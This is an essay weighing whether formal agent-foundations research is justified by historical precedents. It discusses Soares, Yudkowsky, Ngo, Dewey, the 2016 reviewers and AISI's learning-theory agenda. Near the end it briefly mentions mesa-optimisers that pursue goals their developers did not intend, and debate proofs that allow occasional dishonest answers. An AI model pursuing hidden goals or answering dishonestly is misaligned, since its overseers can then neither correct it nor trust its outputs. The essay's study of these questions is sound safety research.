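*AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) makes models carry out the tasks they choose, which gives better evidence than answers alone that preferences affect what models do. It tested twenty leading models from ten providers, and all of them had similar preferences over questions and occupational tasks. But similar preferences across models don't imply that any one model's choices fit a single utility function, and choosing the next task is only one decision. To find out whether a model can be exploited, researchers would have to offer it a series of trades in which it keeps what it buys and remembers what it has paid.

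## How far these precedents justify formal work on agent design

Developers trained the language models in these studies without a theory of how an ideal agent should reason. People who do formal work on agent design, often called agent foundations, believe that developers will need such a theory before they can safely build much more capable systems. Part of their argument is that researchers in chess, probability and computing worked out theories of an ideal that later proved useful.

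### Three versions of the argument

Nate Soares made the argument from precedent in 2015, in *MIRI's Approach*, which explains that MIRI chose its research problems by asking what its researchers still couldn't solve if the task were much simpler. For example, suppose we had a computer the size of Jupiter and wanted only to make as much diamond as possible. If the program received a score from a box that it couldn't tamper with, it could use a version of AIXI's method, treating each short program as a theory of what raises the score. But the real world has no such box, so the program would have to find the carbon atoms in its own model of the world, and keep finding them after it learned that atoms consist of smaller particles. Soares wrote that nobody knew how to program this, even for the Jupiter-sized computer.

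The most cautious version of the argument is about understanding:

1. Someone who can't say how to solve a problem with unlimited computation is missing some of the concepts it requires.
2. Nobody can say how to build an AI system that reliably pursues even a simple goal in the real world, given unlimited computation.
3. So we are missing some of the concepts that such a system requires.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who defends the same method, illustrates the first premise with a programmer writing a chess program. She writes the code that displays the board and reads the moves, and puts off the part that judges how good a move is. When she finally gets to that part, she can't write it, because "goodness" was only a name for something she didn't understand.

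A bolder version is that idealised theory supplies concepts that practice needs. Soares cites Kolmogorov on probability, Alan Turing and Alonzo Church on computation, and Shannon on chess. Each worked out how to solve something in principle, and practitioners later used the resulting concepts. He concludes that researchers can see which foundations are missing and develop them before the technology exists, whatever form it takes. He doesn't expect anyone to run the ideal algorithms. DeepMind's founders, for example, counted Shane Legg's thesis on ideal learning agents among four signs that the time was right to begin, though they weren't trying to build AIXI.

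In the most ambitious version, guarantees proved for ideal agents also hold for real ones. They would be valuable because tests can miss unexpected behaviour. Soares describes a 2002 experiment in which Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary search to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. One resulting circuit used its tracks as a radio receiver and amplified a signal from a nearby computer. Engineers who tested the search only in a simulation without radio waves would not have learned that it could produce such a circuit.

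Neither Soares nor Yudkowsky claims that guarantees carry over automatically. In remarks Soares published with his replies to the 2016 reviewers, Yudkowsky wrote that the complicated parts of MIRI's results would not carry over to real AI systems. He expected the techniques that did carry over to have simple cores, explainable in three paragraphs.

Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs*, found that supporters had made four different cases for the work, often without saying which. The most modest is that the work has some incidental use. The second is that it makes researchers less confused about agents. The third is that it could yield a theory exact enough to build at least one safe agent. The fourth and most demanding is that it could yield a theory that roughly predicts how any agent will behave, including agents built by methods nobody understands.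 The difference between the last two matters a great deal if developers keep training networks, because a design for some other kind of agent would help only if they agreed to use it.

Yudkowsky also lists ways his method can fail. Nobody can run an unbounded solution, so errors that a test would expose may go unnoticed. A theorist may remove the confusing part of a problem along with the complications. For instance, an agent that can simulate its successor exactly can easily decide whether to trust it, but the agent must then be larger than its successor. A theorist may also put everything confusing into an extra term that nobody can calculate. AIXI's rule doesn't cover damage to AIXI's own hardware, and adding a term for "the value of all effects on the agent itself" would complete the formula without explaining anything. Yudkowsky regards a paper that was very easy to write as a warning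 sign. He advises theorists to say exactly what they left out and make it a new requirement.

This is good advice, but it only helps with omissions that theorists notice. Adding the cost of visiting another shop to the model doubles the price, even though that cost looks like a harmless detail.

### Whether unlimited computation clarifies the problem

Some readers of *MIRI's Approach* thought that assuming unlimited computation made the problem harder to see. Jacob Cannell compared modern AI to computer graphics, where programmers use many special approximations, judge them by experiment and rarely prove anything. He suggested testing safety on large groups of childlike AI systems long before any system became superintelligent. Soares replied that extra computing power can't make a problem harder, because we can leave it unused.

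Another commenter replied that the assumption can still lead theorists to ask the wrong question. An agent with unlimited computation can keep one complete model of the world at the level of particles. A theorist who imagines such an agent will ask what happens to the goal of making diamond when atoms are no longer basic in that model. A bounded agent has no single complete model and switches between coarse and detailed ones according to what the task is worth, so its designers need to make sure that "diamond" refers to the same thing in all of them. The commenter expected AI developers to solve this problem anyway, because no generally capable system could work without a solution.

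Soares suspected that a brute-force method for building such many-levelled models would be easier to scale down than Solomonoff induction. He may have been right, but he couldn't show it because nobody had the method. The commenter's point resembles the theory of the second best. Removing one limitation from an agent changes which of its other problems matter, so the simplified problem isn't necessarily part of the original one.

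### Momentum or fitness

In 2018 Richard Ngo asked whether intelligence is more like momentum or more like evolutionary fitness. Momentum has an exact definition, mass times velocity, and physicists can prove things about it. Biologists need the concept of fitness, but they can't write a short formula for a particular animal's fitness, because it depends on the animal's whole body, its genes and its surroundings. Ngo called the view that intelligence is more like momentum "realism about rationality", and he was sceptical of it.

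He expressed the same doubt with two analogies. We usually describe people as agents with consistent beliefs and goals, and this works well in daily life. Extending the description to a far more intelligent agent might be like using Newtonian physics, which is accurate until conditions become extreme, or like using a cave-dweller's intuitions about falling objects to reason about outer space.

Abram Demski, a researcher at MIRI, replied that he expected a theory of agents to be more like the theory of fitness, and that this would be good enough. Biologists have used the concept of fitness to explain, among other things, why animals help their relatives. Suppose half the birds in a population have 10-millimetre beaks and leave one chick each, while the other half have 12-millimetre beaks and leave two. If chicks inherit their parent's beak length, the average rises from 11 to 11.33 millimetres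 in the next generation. That calculation is exact, although the theory doesn't explain why the birds with longer beaks had more chicks.

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, thought such a theory would be too imprecise to build on. Drawing on his idea, Rice and Manheim call a theory precise if it can support at least two further levels of theory or engineering, and imprecise if it can support at most one. Programmers can write a search engine without thinking about transistors because every level in between is extremely reliable. A theory of rationality would have to support changes to machine learning, which would in turn have to support advanced AI, and Shah doubted that it could.

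Daniel Filan answered that higher levels can tolerate mistakes lower down if the theory includes error bounds. Individual transistors fail, but computers still work because their designers allowed for this. Shah said he would be surprised if anyone found bounds for a theory of rationality that were tight enough to be useful. Whether such bounds can be found seems to be the right thing to argue about. Solomonoff's method of prediction has an error bound, and so does the extraction of a model from an agent's choices, but logical induction has none of the kind an engineer would need. The existing bounds don't yet apply to the tasks people give to trained networks.

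Ngo later restated his objection as a claim about limits. He argued that it may make sense to call one agent more intelligent than another, but not to call any agent perfectly intelligent, just as one animal can be fitter than another although no animal is perfectly fit. On this view, intelligence resembles Norton's growing sphere, which has no infinite version to study. AIXI gives this view some support, because which agent counts as ideal depends on an arbitrary choice of universal Turing machine. But the objection can't hold for every ideal in this field, because the FairBot that searches proofs of any length is well defined, and bounded versions behave exactly like it once their limit on proof length is high enough.

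Demski replied that much of MIRI's work moved away from perfect rationality. Logical induction, for example, drops the assumption that a reasoner sees every consequence of its beliefs. Ngo wasn't convinced that it helps to start from an ideal and make it more realistic if the ideal made no sense in the first place.

He has since written, in a comment on Altair's *Agent foundations* (2025), that he now endorses something very close to the view he had criticised, and that researchers should treat sociology and ethics much more like physics. He doesn't return to the question of limits there, so the objection still needs an answer.

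### The 2016 reviewers and Dewey's estimate

The reviewers whom Open Philanthropy consulted in 2016 had a more specific complaint about two papers that were early steps towards logical induction. Both papers proved what a reasoner would eventually do. One reviewer pointed out that a reasoner could meet MIRI's criterion and still be certain of something it hadn't proved, as long as it would correct this given more computation. The reviewer added that another reasoner might never notice a certain kind of pattern and yet be perfectly safe, because it knew how uncertain to be.

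This reviewer wanted to know whether a given system behaves reasonably now, and gave an example from Q-learning, a popular way of training agents with rewards. Q-learning estimates the value of each available action and takes the highest estimate as the value of the situation. Suppose ten actions are all worth 0, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the ten estimates will average about 1.5, so the system overestimates the situation's value. A later method, double Q-learning, uses one set of estimates to choose an action and another to value it. If the two sets are independent, the average in this example is 0. The correction also improved the performance of large neural networks.

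Soares agreed that such research was worthwhile but thought others were well placed to do it. He thought the real disagreement was whether AI research needed a change as large as the one from expert systems to deep learning, and whether dedicated theorists could bring it about. He also agreed with almost everything in another review, which called one paper's setting too general to analyse and its convergence bounds too weak to use. He valued the two papers mainly for what came of combining them. Logical induction is a much stronger result than either, but its theorems still give no guarantee for any particular day.

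Daniel Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, wrote in 2017 that mature formal work on agent design had about a 20% chance of significantly helping researchers build safe advanced AI if they did little other safety research. He was about 75% confident that other approaches were more promising. Allowing for those approaches, he put the chance that the formal work would make a significant difference at about 10%.

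Dewey had found no case in which anyone had used a complete set of axioms for reasoning to predict, explain or fix a problem in an actual AI system. He thought AIXI would already have been used this way if the approach suited systems like those of 2017, though two accomplished researchers told him that AIXI had inspired their work. He also counted the approach's low support among AI researchers as evidence against it. He had considered discounting this because MIRI's work on the philosophy of decision-making, which he believed was good, had also won few supporters. But the few philosophers he knew to have studied that work seriously rated it highly, and he saw no similar sign from AI researchers.

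Dewey's preferred alternative was to train AI systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. He thought such systems would need only a rough idea of what people want in order to avoid killing them or to ask before doing something drastic.

Soares replied that AIXI had little influence because it combined ideas that AI researchers already used. That is probably true, but it makes AIXI a weaker precedent for his argument. He also said that a serious flaw in an advanced AI system would most likely stop it from working, or make it misbehave so obviously that nobody would release it. He worried more about small early choices that are hard to undo. For example, in the early 1970s, the designers of the programming language C decided to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of recording its length, and programs still have security holes as a result.

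Few other funders would support the work. Despite his 10% estimate, Dewey wanted enough of it to continue for people to find out if he was wrong, and he thought MIRI was already about the right size for that.

### Choosing the precedents

We can learn little from a list of famous theories about how often theorising succeeds, because people forget most of the theories that led nowhere. One commenter on *Agent foundations* makes this objection and adds that most mathematics, however elegant, will never have a practical use. Another replies that most experiments also lead nowhere, and that a low success rate is acceptable because a few successes, such as Einstein's thought experiments and information theory, account for so much of scientific progress. The first commenter answers that scientists went on to test those theories against observations.

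Soares's examples also fit his argument less well than they first appear. Insurers and astronomers had used probability successfully long before Kolmogorov. Turing's 1936 paper on computation answered a question in pure mathematics that David Hilbert had posed. Altair had written that Turing was trying to build better computers, but was no longer confident of this after commenters pointed out the paper's purpose. Turing's work shows that a theoretical foundation can exist before the machines that depend on it, but he didn't find it by asking what computer designers would need, which is how MIRI chose its problems.

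In the 2015 discussion, Soares added the example of expert systems, programs that reasoned with large collections of hand-written rules. He said that Judea Pearl and others had replaced a class of improvised methods with probabilistic networks, diagrams that show which facts bear on which others. As Cannell remembered it, though, Pearl's networks quickly took over in only a few areas, such as medical diagnosis, while hand-written rules remained dominant for decades in most others. He said neural networks were now replacing the rules in most areas, though he believed that most robots still ran on hand-written rules in 2015. If he was right, most of the areas that moved away from the rules moved to a method with less theory behind it than Pearl's.

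A fairer sample would include theories chosen by what their inventors hoped for at the start. The table gives five examples.

| Programme | Aim | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Hilbert's programme, 1920s | Prove by simple, finite methods that mathematics is consistent | Gödel's theorems ruled out the original aim, but work on Hilbert's questions led to the theory of computation |
| Shannon's information theory, 1948 | Find how fast messages can travel reliably through a noisy channel | Engineers came close to the theoretical limit in the 1990s |
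| Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic, 1950 | Derive from logic how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis | Carnap found a whole range of possible rules and no logical reason to choose one |
| Japan's Fifth Generation project, 1982 | Build intelligent computers based on logical inference | The project ended in the 1990s with few commercial uses |
| Grammar-based machine translation | Translate with explicit rules of language | Systems trained on existing translations replaced it |

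Five examples can't establish a success rate, and someone else could choose five with a better or worse record. But they show that formal programmes aimed at intelligence have often lost out to methods that learn from data. They also suggest that even a failed programme can produce something valuable, though not necessarily what its founders wanted.

Information theory is a better precedent for MIRI than chess. Suppose a channel flips 11% of bits at random. Shannon proved that a sender who transmits slightly more than two bits for each bit of the message can make errors as rare as she likes, and that nobody can do this with fewer than two. His proof relied on enormous random codes that no receiver could decode in practice. But it gave engineers a number to aim for, and turbo codes, introduced in 1993, came close to it. Later theorems showed that the error rate falls exponentially as the best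 codes get longer, which is the kind of bound that the 2016 reviewers wanted from MIRI.

Engineers could use Shannon's limit because they could measure a channel's noise and calculate the limit from it. The counterpart for an ideal agent would be a formula for the best performance any system could achieve with a given amount of memory, computation and experience. AIXI's formula doesn't provide this.

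### Data that could correct a theory of agents

Astronomers learned from Mercury's orbit that something was wrong with Newton's theory, but it's not obvious what could reveal an error in a theory of agents. Alex Altair, who works at the research group Dovetail, argues in *Agent foundations* that his field isn't quite mathematics or science, because it studies something in the real world but does so almost entirely by proving theorems. He sees no use for experiments in his current work. The very powerful agents that concern him don't exist yet, and he thinks it would be too dangerous to create one as a test. He adds that people have already seen enough agents in ordinary life but don't understand what they have seen.

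One commenter objects that we already have two kinds of partial agent to study, humans and AI models. If the theory doesn't apply to either, they see no reason to expect it to apply to the first dangerous AI systems. Another commenter compares the field to string theory, which concerns energies that no experiment can reach. Altair replies that after more than three years of work he has no finished theory to test, and that he constantly worries whether his assumptions match reality.

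Altair's answers are hard to reconcile. He says he wants a theory that makes testable predictions about current and near-future systems, but also that existing AI models don't show the phenomenon he is trying to understand. If they don't, a failed prediction about them would be easy to dismiss.

One reader argued in a separate response that the field is still choosing its basic definitions and that thought experiments are the right tool for this. The reader also argued that we have to rely on deduction because we can't learn about an uncontrollable AI system by trial and error. But we can't establish by deduction whether the premises are true. Rubinstein's generals reason flawlessly from the assumption that each can follow an argument through a hundred steps, and only observation can show whether real generals can.

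Another commenter doubted that a theory of agents would be as tidy as the theory of computation, and gave an example from biology in which theorists needed earlier measurements to know what to explain. Max Kleiber had found that an animal's energy use grows roughly as its mass to the power of 3/4, so an animal 10,000 times heavier uses only about 1,000 times as much energy. Decades later, Geoffrey West and colleagues derived this exponent from the geometry of the networks that carry supplies around the body.

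A few people have started to look for comparable data on AI. One commenter says they predicted that language models would do reasonably well at Solomonoff's prediction task without special training, and that this appears to be true. Peter Bloem found that training a network first on similar data also helps it predict ordinary text. The commenter admits that the connection is very loose, and many theories would lead us to expect a good predictor to do well at prediction tasks.

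Mercury's unexplained motion was informative because astronomers could calculate the rest of its motion. We already know that language models depart from the axioms of expected utility, but we have no theory that predicts how large the departures should be for a model of a given size. If a theory predicted them from the model's memory and training, theorists could measure any error and use it to correct the theory.

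### What trained networks change

MIRI no longer puts most of its effort into this work. In its 2024 strategy update, MIRI recalled that Soares had described a research push begun in 2017 as having "largely failed". That push was separate from agent foundations, which MIRI continued to support on a smaller scale in 2021 and 2022. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, MIRI's governance team favours building the means to restrict dangerous AI internationally, followed by a coordinated halt to frontier AI work. In August and September 2026, MIRI's governance blog covered training thresholds and ways to verify how much computing power developers use. According to a commenter on MIRI's June 2024 newsletter, several former members set up a network for agent foundations but received little money, and researchers mostly had to apply for funding separately.

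This doesn't show that the theory can't succeed. Deep Blue beat Kasparov 47 years after Shannon's paper on computer chess. An organisation that expects dangerous AI much sooner than that could reasonably stop working on the theory even if it believed it was possible.

The success of trained networks weakens the argument from understanding as a claim about what people can build. Soares wrote that someone who can't describe a brute-force solution probably isn't ready to design a practical one. But developers can produce a network by training it, without being able to describe what it does. Soares once imagined asking a programmer from the future how her AI system builds its model of the world, and expected her to explain the algorithm. He also mentioned the possibility that she wouldn't know, because it was just a big neural network she had trained for a long time, and so far that answer is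 closer to the truth.

The UK's AI Security Institute makes a similar point in *Learning Theory*, a call for research. The institute asks why some of the most common training techniques work at all, and warns that without a predictive theory, developers are building advanced AI by trial and error. Soares could fairly say this is the danger he had in mind. He and the 2016 reviewers agreed that developers were unlikely to gain a principled understanding by default.

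The argument that theory supplies useful concepts has held up better. A language model gives a probability to each possible next word, and training penalises it by −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the word that actually comes next. The penalty is 1.39 if p is 0.25 and 0.69 if p is 0.5. So probability theory has been useful for a kind of system Kolmogorov never imagined, as Soares said a general theory should be.

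It's harder to find such a use for the newer mathematics of ideal agents. AISI does ask whether training can produce a "mesa-optimiser", a trained system that runs its own search for ways to reach a goal, which may differ from the one its developers intended. Evan Hubinger and colleagues introduced the term in a 2019 paper associated with MIRI. But the concept spread without any theorem about an ideal agent, and one participant in the debate over Ngo's post named the paper as an exception to MIRI's usual mathematical style.

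Guarantees are hardest to carry over to trained networks. AISI wants guarantees for agents that can run on the hardware used for leading models, rather than for "theoretical proxies such as Solomonoff inductors". One of its open problems is to find a way to prefer simple explanations for which a computer could work out, in a reasonable time, the best plan and how much an agent loses by having to learn.

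Even a theory of the networks themselves needs idealisations. Training changes a network's weights in small steps that reduce its error, and theorists often study the limit in which the steps are infinitely small. For a single weight w with an error of kw²/2, each step multiplies w by 1 − ηk, where η sets the size of the step. If ηk is 0.1, ten steps reduce w to 35% of its starting value, close to the 37% that the limit predicts. But if ηk is 2.1, w changes sign at every step and its magnitude grows by a tenth, whereas in the limit it shrinks smoothly to zero. A theorem about the limit is therefore useful only for training runs whose steps are small enough.

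AISI points to similar gaps in proofs about debate, a method in which AI systems argue over an answer so that a person can judge it more easily. Some of these proofs describe what happens at equilibrium, so they apply only if training gets close enough to one. Others guarantee honesty in all but a small fraction of cases. If that fraction were one in a thousand, a system that made a million decisions could be dishonest in about a thousand of them, and no one could tell from the proof which ones.
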